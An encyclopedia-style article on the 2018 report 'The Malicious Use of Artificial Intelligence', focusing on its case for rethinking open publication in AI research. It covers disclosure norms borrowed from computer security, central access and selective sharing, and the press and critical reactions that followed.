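# The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" and its case for rethinking openness in AI research

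## How AI research and computer security shared findings before 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a report on how people could use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm, and on what researchers and governments might do about it in advance. Its 26 authors, from 14 institutions in Britain and the United States, published it in February 2018. The report defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Most of its hundred pages deal with threats such as automated hacking, weaponised drones and targeted propaganda. A shorter part is about whether AI researchers should go on publishing everything by default. The alternatives it discusses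 come mainly from computer security, a field with long experience of findings that help attackers.

The question arises because AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same systems, and the same knowledge of how to build them, for good or harm. The term can also refer more narrowly to technology with both civilian and military uses. A researcher who publishes a method for copying a particular person's voice helps both patients who have lost the ability to speak and fraudsters who want to impersonate someone on a call to their bank.

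### Machine learning: post it now

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" concentrates on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs get better at a task by training on data. Researchers in this branch often put their papers online before peer reviewers had accepted them. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv, a free online repository that does not require peer review, for papers from 63 selective computer science conferences over a decade. The share of papers they found there rose from about 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. It was over 60% in machine learning and close to zero in some other areas. At the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, 278 of the 427 accepted papers were on arXiv, 204 of them before the conference announced its decisions. The true figures were probably a little higher, since Sutton and Gong counted only exact title matches and ignored researchers'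 own websites.

AI researchers posted papers before peer review partly for speed. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and researchers whose paper is rejected may wait months for the next deadline. Some good papers were rejected several times. Posting first let other groups read a paper and build on it while it was still under review. Sutton and Gong noted that follow-up work sometimes appeared in the same conference session as the paper it built on. Small groups and researchers in poorer countries also benefited, because they could read new work as soon as the large laboratories did. The main drawback was that posting weakened anonymous review, since a reviewer who has seen the posted version knows who wrote it. One conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, made all its submissions and reviews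 public, and grew from 67 submissions in 2013 to 647 in 2017.

Machine learning researchers defended free access to papers when publishers restricted it. In October 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning*, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Thomas Dietterich, resigned together. In their letter, in Jordan's *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (2001), they objected to annual subscriptions of $1,050 for an institution and $120 for an individual when articles could be distributed over the Internet at almost no cost. The editors supported a free rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

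Dietterich also organised the next revolt, two months after the malicious-use report came out. The publisher Springer Nature had announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, to begin in January 2019. On 28 April 2018 Dietterich released a petition whose signatories promised not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatories three days later. By 15 May there were about 3,000, according to a *Science* article that Price (2018) quoted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors a fee. The boycott is good evidence that researchers cared about free circulation, but because the dispute was about money and access, it is much weaker evidence of what they would have done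 with a result that could hurt people.

### Papers, code and weights

Besides a paper, a machine learning project produces the code that carries out the method, the data the model learned from, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Computing the weights can take a great deal of expensive machine time, but anyone with a copy can run or modify the model without paying for that computation.

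Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a paper's ideas, its code and its model weights each help a different sort of reader. New ideas matter most to skilled people who could not quite have reached them alone. Code helps less skilled people more, because an expert could rebuild the program from the paper. Weights help most when someone cannot afford to train the model. Brundage and colleagues similarly described openness as a range, from a rough description through pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English) to a trained model with source code and tutorials. The less a group releases, the more skill and computing power others, including both criminals and graduate students, need to recreate the result.

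AI researchers shared code and data much less often than the ideal of openness called for. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) checked 400 papers from two general AI conference series, published between 2013 and 2016, against a list of what an independent team would need to repeat the work. About half of the papers shared data. None documented everything on the list, and the average paper documented around a quarter of it. Only 6% came with code, according to Futurism's *The specter of replication*. Those two series cover all of AI, and conferences specific to machine learning seem to have done better, though not by as much as the field's reputation would suggest. At NeurIPS, the largest of them, fewer than half of the 2018 papers came with code, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. The figure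 reached 74.4% a year later, after the organisers began telling authors that they expected code.

The details a paper omits can matter a lot. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 machine learning papers without relying on the original code. The attempt succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped, and for 4% of those whose authors never replied. Selection may explain some of that gap, since authors who trust their results are more likely to reply.

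Before 2018, AI laboratories were already choosing what to release. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few laboratories always published a complete system that others could run, and that their reasons were often practical or commercial. Some groups published source code but left out the settings that made it work. Brundage and colleagues wrote that researchers who held a result back usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to stop a rival from reaching the next result first, and seldom because they feared misuse.

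### Computer security: tell the vendor first

Fear of misuse had shaped how computer security researchers published their findings. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. Researchers call it a zero-day until it becomes publicly known, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. If the finder publishes it immediately, every attacker can learn of a flaw that nobody can yet fix, but if the finder stays silent, users remain exposed to the next person who discovers it, who may be a criminal.

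The usual solution is responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the affected party privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has organised such disclosures since 1988, and its staff call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. By August 2017, Householder, Wassermann and colleagues had written a manual for it, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the finder first discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor's analysts then check that the report is accurate and decide how urgent it is, and the vendor prepares a remedy, ideally a software patch.

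An invented flaw in a photo viewer shows how coordinated disclosure might work. On 6 March 2017, a university researcher notices that the program does not check the size written at the start of an image file. If that size is false, the program writes data into memory it should not touch, and an attacker could use a carefully prepared file to take over the computer. On 8 March she writes to the company's security team, attaching a file that makes the program crash, and tells nobody else. The company's analysts reproduce the crash on 10 March, rate the flaw as urgent, and agree with her that she will publish on 7 April. On 24 March the programmers finish a patch, a few lines of code that compare the stated size with the real one. After a week of testing, the company releases the update on 31 March, and most copies of the program install it automatically.

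On 7 April the researcher publishes an account that names the affected versions, explains the mistake, and includes the file that crashes an old copy of the software. Security researchers call such a file a proof of concept. Other people can use it to confirm that the flaw is real and to check whether their own copy is safe. She does not publish the working exploit, which is the file that would take over a computer.

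Until 31 March nobody can install a fix, so she and the company are relying on no one else finding the same flaw. After 7 April, anyone who has not updated is in more danger than before, because attackers can read her account too. She also depends on the company to act. If it had ignored her, she could have taken the report to a third party such as CERT/CC.

A month is a realistic delay before publishing a vulnerability, though the evidence is thin. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that vendors can often make a patch within weeks, and one of their interviewees put the usual delay at around one month. The researcher and the vendor negotiate the period case by case. Brundage and colleagues noted that the researcher often gets some protection from legal action in return. By 2018 the custom was so well established that leading security conferences included it in their submission criteria.

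In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire gave reasons for publishing a software flaw once a patch is out. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise his argument, software flaws are hard to keep secret for long, and programmers who know about a flaw will repair it. Swire contrasted this with a minefield, where the army that laid it has little to learn from outsiders and good reason to keep the map secret.

### Biology and cryptography

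Researchers in biosecurity and cryptography were, on the whole, more guarded than those who look for software flaws. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 backed a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources), and research on ways to contain the altered organisms followed. Specialist bodies now classify microorganisms by risk. Outright restrictions on publication have stayed rare in biotechnology, and biologists have argued at length over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand a threat. Brundage and colleagues cited that debate as an example of the kind of discussion AI needed. They also saw a warning in cryptography, where governments had tried to control exports of encryption software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen states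 on trade in arms and dual-use goods. Encryption algorithms resemble AI systems in several ways: they are immaterial, run on general-purpose computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Officials might therefore apply the same controls to AI by default, which the report called "a path we should avoid, or at least take very cautiously."

### The Oxford workshop and the authors

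The report grew out of a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. The 36 listed participants included lawyers, specialists in autonomous weapons, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, and machine learning researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so there is no public record of who argued for what.

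The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups to work through possible attacks, then possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda, and voted on which measures looked useful and tractable. That vote probably helps explain why the passages on openness consist largely of questions for further study. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who attended and to other experts.

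Sixteen of the 26 authors had been at the workshop. Eleven of the 26 worked at the two institutes that Brundage and Avin came from, both of which study threats to humanity's long-term survival. There were fewer security practitioners. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson worked at Endgame, a security company, and Peter Eckersley worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, which the University of Cambridge's press announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, described as a non-profit research company. OpenAI was the only organisation on the author list whose main business was building AI models. The authors disagreed on some points, and wrote that many of their disagreements would last until there was more data on how threats and responses developed.

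## What the report proposed

Brundage and colleagues made their proposals in a chapter called "Interventions" and added a long list of questions in an appendix. The chapter opens with four recommendations that they thought people could act on immediately, followed by a research agenda of measures that they thought deserved further study. All the detailed ideas about openness are in the research agenda. The authors said that their work was exploratory and that very specific proposals might turn out not to be viable.

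### The four recommendations

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI, and that they avoid rules that impede research unless the benefits are large enough to justify them. It urged AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously by letting the risk of misuse influence their choice of projects and the norms of their field, and by contacting the people concerned when they could foresee a harmful application. The report also recommended looking for good practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopting the ones that suited AI. The main example was red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. Finally, it called for more people to join the discussion, including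 civil society groups, national security experts, ethicists and businesses that use AI.

The first two recommendations respond to a worry raised at the Oxford workshop. Policymakers who do not understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear such rules, or fear for their field's reputation and funding, may avoid the subject, and then policymakers learn even less.

The report does not mention publication in its four recommendations, though norms about what to publish would be among those that researchers might reconsider. Openness is one of four priority areas in its research agenda. Another covers methods from computer security, including red teaming and the private reporting of flaws in AI systems, and the appendix adds cash bounties for reporting such flaws. The remaining two are professional responsibility (ethics teaching, standards and whistleblower protection) and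 a mix of technical and legal measures.

### Why open sharing might help attackers

The case for rethinking openness begins with how easily AI spreads. An attacker may struggle to pay for powerful computers or drones, but can usually get software and scientific findings easily. Brundage and colleagues wrote that other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and that many papers came with source code.

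Easy copying matters because AI can replace skilled labour. The report's main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a friend or colleague of a particular victim. The fraudster has to pick someone worth deceiving, find out whom that person knows, and write a believable message. This takes time and skill, so most criminals send crude messages in bulk instead. A program that did the research and writing would let unskilled people attempt spear phishing and skilled people do far more of it. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had already built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and a high proportion of the targets clicked on the link in the tweet.

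Researchers who share every new capability by default also improve the tools available to criminals and hostile states. The authors therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication for security reasons. They expected attackers to become able to do significantly more harm if the latest research remained openly accessible for another five years.

In early 2018, malicious use of AI was still largely a forecast. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI, and its examples of offensive uses in computer security all came from researchers trying to improve defences. The report noted, however, that investigators might not be able to distinguish an AI-based attack from ordinary automation. It also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI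 within a year.

Openness also has benefits, which the report called clear and well recognised. Researchers can build on one another's work, collaborate more easily, and turn theory into useful products. Defenders read the same papers as attackers and use them to build better filters for spam and malicious software. Brundage and colleagues showed that open sharing can also do harm, but they did not try to measure the harms or the benefits. One of the questions they wanted people to investigate was whether the harms outweigh the benefits for any given type of result.

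"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" said that limits on the spread of code would probably not succeed fully on their own, because some people would ignore them and a determined, well-funded attacker could steal the code. Limits were more likely to work against less capable attackers, provided that developers also made systems more secure and policymakers became more aware of the threats.

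The closest thing to a test of restricting a technique came in late 2017, when people began using face-swapping software to make fake pornographic videos, known as deepfakes. After heavy press coverage, Reddit and other websites cracked down on the videos and on discussion of the technique. The report states that this likely slowed the spread at least somewhat, mainly among less sophisticated users, but gives no figures. Because the websites acted after the software was in circulation, the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if researchers withheld a method from the start.

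The report also anticipated that a company might call a result dangerous just to keep it from competitors. It said that nobody should use fears of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires. Anyone who brought a restrictive practice into AI from another field should explain their reasons publicly, so that a range of people could evaluate them. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because the best evidence about whether a model is dangerous is often the model itself, which outsiders would not have. The report named no body that might check such claims.

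### Assessing the risks before publishing

Pre-publication risk assessment means analysing what would happen if a particular capability became widely available, and deciding on that basis whether, and how fully, to publish it. The report considered this for technical areas of special concern, naming digital security and adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems, such as altering images so that a program misidentifies them. It also asked whether such assessments would be premature and, if so, what would have to change first. In 2018 few critical systems depended on AI, and nobody knew well which research mattered most for security.

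An assessor can choose any degree of openness. A diagram in the appendix arranges the options in a line, from a vague description to trained models with code and tutorials. The diagram is a sketch and isn't based on measurements. The report suggests that openness might have more than one dimension, and computing power is an obvious candidate for a second. The appendix also raises the question of whether anyone can estimate how much skill and computing power each kind of release saves people who copy the work. Until someone can, an assessor who decides to publish pseudocode but not code can only guess how many people this will stop from copying it.

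"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" used voice cloning as its example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. Lyrebird, a Montreal company, was reportedly about to offer voice cloning as a service. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Lyrebird's system first learned from many hours of speech by different people and could then imitate a new speaker from a one-minute recording. The company demonstrated it with a synthetic conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and planned to sell it to developers for audiobooks, digital assistants and people with disabilities.

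Brundage and colleagues thought that criminals could use a voice-cloning system for automated spear phishing, and that propagandists could use it for disinformation. In favour of openness, they wrote that security researchers could use cloned voices to test an organisation's defences. They did not say which consideration should carry more weight.

Lyrebird responded with a warning on its website that people could use its software to impersonate others or tamper with recorded evidence. It said it hoped everyone would soon know that voices could be copied. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, told Scientific American that there was no way to stop people from making fraudulent audio with the technology. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed a buzz and a lack of breathing sounds in Lyrebird's output, and thought convincing real-time copies were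 still a few years off.

If Baumann was right, withholding the method might have given banks and courts some time to prepare. How much time would have depended on how soon other developers released similar systems, and DeepMind had announced its own humanlike speech system, WaveNet, the year before. An assessor therefore has to estimate both how much harm a method could do and how soon someone else will publish it. With voice cloning, the criminal uses are at least easy to foresee. One question in the appendix is whether people can identify, in advance and with high confidence, capabilities that are ripe for abuse. That would be much harder for a general improvement in how models learn.

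The harm these assessments do depends on how often they end in a restriction. Biologists restrict very few papers, and the authors thought that a similar number in AI might not do much harm. If restrictions became as common as they are for software flaws, the field would need new institutions to balance the interests of everyone affected. The authors imagined a coordinating body that would hold a paper back until somebody had developed safety measures or a secure way to deploy the system. The body would also protect the researchers' claim to have made the discovery first, so that a cautious group wouldn't lose the credit to a less cautious rival.

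The report cited computer security conferences as a precedent. The call for papers for the 2017 NDSS Symposium, a network security conference, required anyone reporting a potentially high-impact vulnerability to discuss their plan for responsible disclosure. The programme committee could reject a paper without enough evidence that its authors had addressed the ethical and legal concerns. The organisers kept the same wording for 2019. Planning how to disclose one flaw is less demanding than the assessment that Brundage and colleagues described for AI, in which an assessor would have to predict how strangers might use a general capability and then decide how much of the work to release.

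The appendix also raises the question of what kinds of assessment AI researchers would be willing to consider. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues partly answered it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), using a September and October 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The team included Allan Dafoe, an author of the 2018 report. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 answered at least some of the questions. Twenty percent strongly agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, and another 39% somewhat agreed.

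That majority is limited evidence of support for withholding research. Zhang and colleagues defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. A researcher could agree to that and still object to a decision not to publish. The response rate was also only 17%, and academics were more likely to reply than people in industry.

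In the same survey, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Support for compulsory sharing was therefore weak at the most open end of the 2018 diagram, where the risk of misuse would be greatest. The 22% figure does not measure concern about misuse, since some respondents may have been thinking of commercial secrets or the work of preparing a model for release. It does suggest that a laboratory could keep its weights private without breaking a rule that most of the field held.

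### Access through a central provider

Under central access licensing, customers can use a capability without receiving the code or weights behind it. For example, a customer uploads a photograph, and the provider's computers run the model and return a list of the objects in the picture. Companies were already selling image recognition this way, as well as sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is favourable or hostile. Brundage and colleagues asked whether this commercial arrangement could also serve as a security measure.

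A provider can forbid malicious use in its terms and conditions, which gives it clear legal grounds for action against a customer who breaks them. It can also limit how fast anyone uses the service. Suppose a provider offers a program that writes personalised emails and limits each account to 200 a day. A small business would hardly notice the limit, but a fraudster who wanted to send a million messages in one day would need 5,000 accounts, which would be laborious and conspicuous to open. The limit would not hinder a fraudster who needed only one message to deceive a finance director. The report claimed only that speed limits might prevent some large-scale harmful uses.

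Pricing might have a similar effect. In the 1990s, computer scientists proposed requiring a sender's computer to perform a small calculation for every email, which would barely affect ordinary people but would burden spammers heavily. By the same logic, a provider could set its charges to make automated spear phishing unprofitable. The report acknowledged that the email idea was contested, citing one paper arguing that it would not work and another arguing that it could.

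Central access has several weaknesses, most of which the appendix covers. One is model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to reconstruct or imitate the model. The attacker then has a private copy without rate limits or terms of use. Capping queries slows extraction and may also hinder attacks that recover personal information from the training data. The report asked how effective extraction was in different settings and how much query caps would inconvenience honest users.

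The provider also has to recognise misuse, which is difficult when a harmful request looks like a harmless one. An email asking a colleague to check an attached invoice could be routine business or the start of a fraud. The report left open how well a provider could tell the difference.

Central access can last only until outsiders can build something equally good, and theft of the model would end it sooner. The authors thought that processing power, data and expertise might spread, and asked how central access could remain viable if they did. In a separate passage on hardware, they described a possible chip from which nobody could copy a trained model without first deleting the original. They knew of no secure processors developed specifically for AI, and existing secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones.

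When a model is available only through a provider, well-intentioned researchers cannot study or alter it either. The authors wondered whether cloud services were flexible enough for experimental work. If not, central access might suit finished systems better than research in progress.

The most serious objection to central access is that it gives providers more power. Managers could approve a harmful use of their own system, or a single employee could misuse it. A provider could also build in a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, and customers might never discover it. Some workshop participants thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

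Brundage and colleagues mentioned this view but covered only direct malicious use, not wider effects on society. Central access reduces a danger they examined and may increase one they mostly set aside, so it looks better in their analysis than it might in a broader one. They did recognise both benefits and risks of centralisation in computer security. Google's spam filter protects a huge number of people and improves by learning from all their mail, but an attacker who breaks into a central system can do correspondingly more damage.

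### Sharing with selected organisations

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested that researchers might share some results only with people and organisations that met certain criteria, such as effective information security and adherence to ethical norms. This would apply to results that may be useful to a few organisations but harmful if everyone has them. The report's example was research that uses AI to attack software, which trusted organisations could use to find vulnerabilities and criminals could use to break in. Members of the sharing group might also have to accept random inspections by one another or by an outside agency they had all agreed on.

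The members would then study the safety of the shared work together. This would bring some of the benefit of open-source software, which many people can check for problems, with less risk that the work would spread. If they concluded that wider release would do no harm, the researchers would publish the work, so selective sharing could be temporary.

The model for this came from groups in which companies pool information about cyberattacks. One kind, the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), collects and analyses threat information and passes it to its members, who own or operate critical infrastructure. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* traces the idea to a US presidential directive of 22 May 1998. The federal government then asked each infrastructure sector to set up its own ISAC, and some did so as early as 1999. An executive order in the Federal Register (2015) instructed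 the Secretary of Homeland Security to encourage a more flexible version, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization, which companies could form by region as well as by industry.

The authors called these groups only "somewhat analogous", and the differences are large. A warning about an attack helps a company protect itself and does little harm if it spreads further. A powerful hacking system is itself dangerous, so one careless member of a group sharing it could defeat the purpose of restricting access. Members of an ISAC also face common enemies, whereas AI developers would be giving valuable technology to their competitors. The authors asked how such organisations could build trust in one another, and suggested that access to a shared computing cluster might give them a reason to join.

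The report also left the scope of the sharing arrangement open. The arrangement might cover code, research papers or even informal notes, and it might apply to every new development in AI or only to selected ones. Applying it only to some would require someone to decide first which were hazardous, so selective sharing would depend on pre-publication risk assessment. The report noted that these two ideas partly overlap with each other and with central access.

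The developers of a voice-cloning system, for instance, might begin with an assessment and find full publication too risky. They could then publish a paper without the code, sell access under terms that forbid impersonation, give the system to a few banks that want to test their telephone security, or do all three.

### Lessons from other dual-use technologies

The last idea about openness was to study how other fields had dealt with dual-use technology, including nuclear technology, biological engineering, cryptography, and chemicals that can be made into weapons or explosives. Over many years these fields had built up informal norms, such as review before publication, and laws, such as export controls. The authors wanted to know which of these norms and laws would suit AI, and whether any field had dealt with its dual-use problems well. They also wanted to learn from failures, and warned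 in particular against copying the export controls on encryption.

Before borrowing a rule, policymakers have to decide what it should apply to. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" considers whether to control the whole field, individual algorithms, software, data or hardware. Nuclear agreements rely on monitoring fissile material, which is physical and hard to make, whereas algorithms aren't physical and anyone can copy them easily. Computing hardware is the AI input most like fissile material, and the report's appendix discusses whether it could be tracked. A public or partly public database of the world's computing resources might help to predict who could mount AI-based attacks or defences. Governments would also need something like it if they wanted to limit how people used the hardware.

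It was unclear whether a database of computing hardware should include video game consoles, which made up a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI. The report also warned that such a database might encourage a wasteful race to own the most hardware.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also cited two occasions when researchers had taken the lead in dealing with risks from their own work: the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA at Asilomar and a 1968 NATO conference at Garmisch, Germany. At Garmisch, participants including the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra discussed why important software was so often late, over budget and hard to maintain. Many of the practices they outlined later became standard in software engineering. Asilomar is the more relevant example because biologists there supported a pause in certain experiments, while fixing the unreliable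 software discussed at Garmisch did not require anyone to stop publishing.

### How firmly the authors recommended these ideas

In the research agenda, the authors posed three new arrangements for sharing as questions: whether some results should go through a risk assessment, whether central access could provide a template, and whether selective sharing could be arranged. They wrote that they did not wish to "propose a specific solution" and wanted to encourage discussion of when the case against open sharing might outweigh the case for it.

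The report's language is firmer in a later chapter, "Strategic Analysis", which considers how the contest between attackers and defenders might develop over more than five years. Brundage and colleagues did not claim to know how it would end. They thought governments and large companies would adopt new defences first, and that the remaining danger would depend on whether attacks or defences developed faster. In such a world, they wrote, pre-publication risk assessment would be "vital", along with responsible disclosure and a strong ethical culture among AI researchers.

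The chapter ends with a call to act on the recommendations immediately, despite the authors' disagreements. Its first example is analysing new openness models and, "where appropriate", experimenting with them, although none of the four recommendations mentions openness. The authors did not ask any laboratory to withhold any particular result, but they thought a laboratory that wanted to experiment could start before others had answered all the questions in the appendix.

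"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted that defences would probably succeed where the solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited people's existing incentives. By that standard, central access had the best prospects, because companies were already making money from it. Selective sharing would require competitors to cooperate, and pre-publication assessment might require researchers to give up some of the credit their careers depend on.

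The authors expected restrictions on powerful AI to become more common as developers and regulators came to see how people could misuse it. They hoped reports like theirs would prompt the change, but thought it might take a serious attack or a scandal. They were very unsure whether any particular restriction would work. In the appendix, they also raised the more immediate question of how researchers would come to adopt pre-publication risk assessment if no regulation required it, but they did not answer it.

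## First reactions and early policy effects in 2018

The report's four recommendations did not mention its authors' doubts about open publication. The organisations that released the report on 20 February 2018 could therefore choose how much to emphasise those doubts, and some emphasised them more than others.

### How the co-releasing organisations presented it

OpenAI gave openness the most attention. Its announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by Clark, Page and Amodei, reduced the report's recommendations to three: acknowledge that AI is dual-use, learn from computer security, and broaden the discussion. Under the first, they listed "potential solutions": pre-publication risk assessment, selective sharing, and ways to make dual-use concerns part of scientific norms. The report had posed the first two of these solutions as questions for further study, but anyone who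 read only the announcement would have taken them for part of the report's main advice. Clark, Page and Amodei did not mention central access licensing, which OpenAI would adopt two years later. They added that OpenAI had spent two years working out its internal policies on these issues and now wanted to discuss them more widely.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's announcement was a few paragraphs long and did not mention openness. EFF was particularly concerned that computers are too insecure to be a good foundation for machine learning systems that do important work, and that AI might in turn affect computer security. Engineers could address much of this by building safer computers, without anyone withholding research.

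The University of Cambridge's announcement warned of "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists" in its opening sentence. It mentioned openness much further down, in a list of possible interventions, as "exploring different models of openness in information sharing". A journalist could not have told from that phrase whether the report favored more openness or less.

### Press coverage

Most reporters wrote about the threats. In *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, written for *Fortune*, Vanian (2018) highlighted phishing, criminals' use of machine learning, fake news and more destructive weapons. He mentioned cooperation with policymakers and a code of ethics as remedies, but did not discuss publication. The news agency AFP retold one of the report's invented scenarios, in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into the German finance ministry and kills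 the minister.

Journalists who did mention restrictions tended to make them sound firmer than they were. AFP, in a story SecurityWeek ran as *Top Experts Warn Against ‘Malicious Use’ of AI*, reported that the authors had called on policymakers and companies to "impose security restrictions on some research". AIwire's *AI ‘Dual Use’ Poses New Security Threats* (2018) told readers that developers must consider and mitigate malicious uses before they release any code. MIT Technology Review ran a headline about experts calling for "more secrecy on AI". The report had only raised such restrictions as questions. AFP also put policymakers and companies in charge of the restrictions, whereas the report mainly discussed what researchers might agree to do themselves.

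Vice's article followed the report most closely. It mentioned the different openness models, named central access licensing, and quoted the authors' five-year warning about open access. It also connected the subject to deepfakes, whose makers had adapted TensorFlow, a free machine learning library that Google engineers originally developed. Deepfakes show how open tools help people who misuse them, but restricting a general-purpose library like TensorFlow could also have harmed its many legitimate users. Vice exaggerated when it wrote that central access could "ensure" that AI stayed out of the wrong hands, since the report had listed several ways central access could fail.

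Two outlets seem to have got the proposal backwards. SiliconANGLE's *It's true, says new report* (2018) told readers that there must be "total transparency" around the development of AI. According to Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, the report recommended that developers consider "the powers of data sharing and openness", and the writer added "good luck with that". Both articles quote statements that also appear in Cambridge's press release, and Gizmodo's list of remedies closely follows the one there, so the release's vague wording is a likely source of the confusion.

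The press therefore did overstate the proposals in places, but it more often left them out.

### The critics

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the report exaggerated the danger. He told Gizmodo that criminals already used simple machine learning to make their attacks more efficient, but he called it only an "auxiliary accelerator" and said the attacks succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. He added that defenders were using machine learning too, and that developing AI usually took long-term investment that criminals could not afford. He did not expect AI to create substantial new risks in digital security for at least five years.

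His point about basic security is strong. If a company has not installed last year's updates, an attacker hardly needs AI to break in. The argument about cost is weaker, because criminals do not have to pay to develop a system that somebody else has published. If expense kept them out, that was a reason to think carefully before giving away finished models.

The five-year period of Kolochenko's forecast ended in February 2023. By about early 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency was warning that criminals were developing their own generative AI and selling it as a service, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Colgrain said in a debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), that every week brought a new story of malicious use. The forecast may therefore have held for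 most of the five years, but not for long afterwards.

A blogger made a more basic criticism in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018). Security professionals calculate risk by multiplying an event's probability by its impact. The report estimated neither, and repeatedly called its scenarios "plausible". This is a serious gap for anyone applying its ideas about openness. Someone deciding whether to publish a voice-cloning method needs at least a rough idea of how many frauds it would enable and how much they would cost, to compare with the benefits. In the authors' defence, they knew of no documented AI attacks on which to base estimates.

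The same blogger read the passage on openness as an important admission by EFF, which the blogger counted among the "throw the doors open" organisations. That probably reads too much into it, because only one author came from EFF and EFF's announcement did not discuss the point.

Alan Smeaton, who directed a data analytics centre at Dublin City University, welcomed the report but thought it impossible to regulate how people use AI. In Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), he argued that nobody can anticipate how a new technology will later be used. He considered rules about personal data more practical, and the European Union's were due to take effect that May. His objection also applies to pre-publication risk assessment, especially for general methods, although he was not discussing publication.

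Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* was a direct reply to the report's case for rethinking openness. Its writer argued that AI systems can become fairer only if researchers can examine one another's code, and that open systems could also be harder to hack. The writer also argued that companies would build stronger systems by working together than by hiding behind "proprietary shields", and suggested that an "Algorithm Safety Board" of experts might test an AI system before its release, much as clinical trials test a drug.

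These arguments conflict with the report less than the headline suggests. The fairness argument is strongest for systems that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant loans or parole. The report's example for selective sharing was software that finds ways to break into computers. A laboratory could open the first kind to inspection and still restrict the second. A board of experts would not require public release either. Futurism's writer agreed that researchers should think twice before making everything open by default.

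AI researchers protested more loudly in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that some of them called the decision a media stunt. In 2018 they had only a set of questions to object to, and no laboratory had yet withheld anything from them on those grounds.

### OpenAI's Charter

In April 2018, less than two months after the report, OpenAI published a charter of principles. Most of it concerns artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the last commitment, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to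 become more important.

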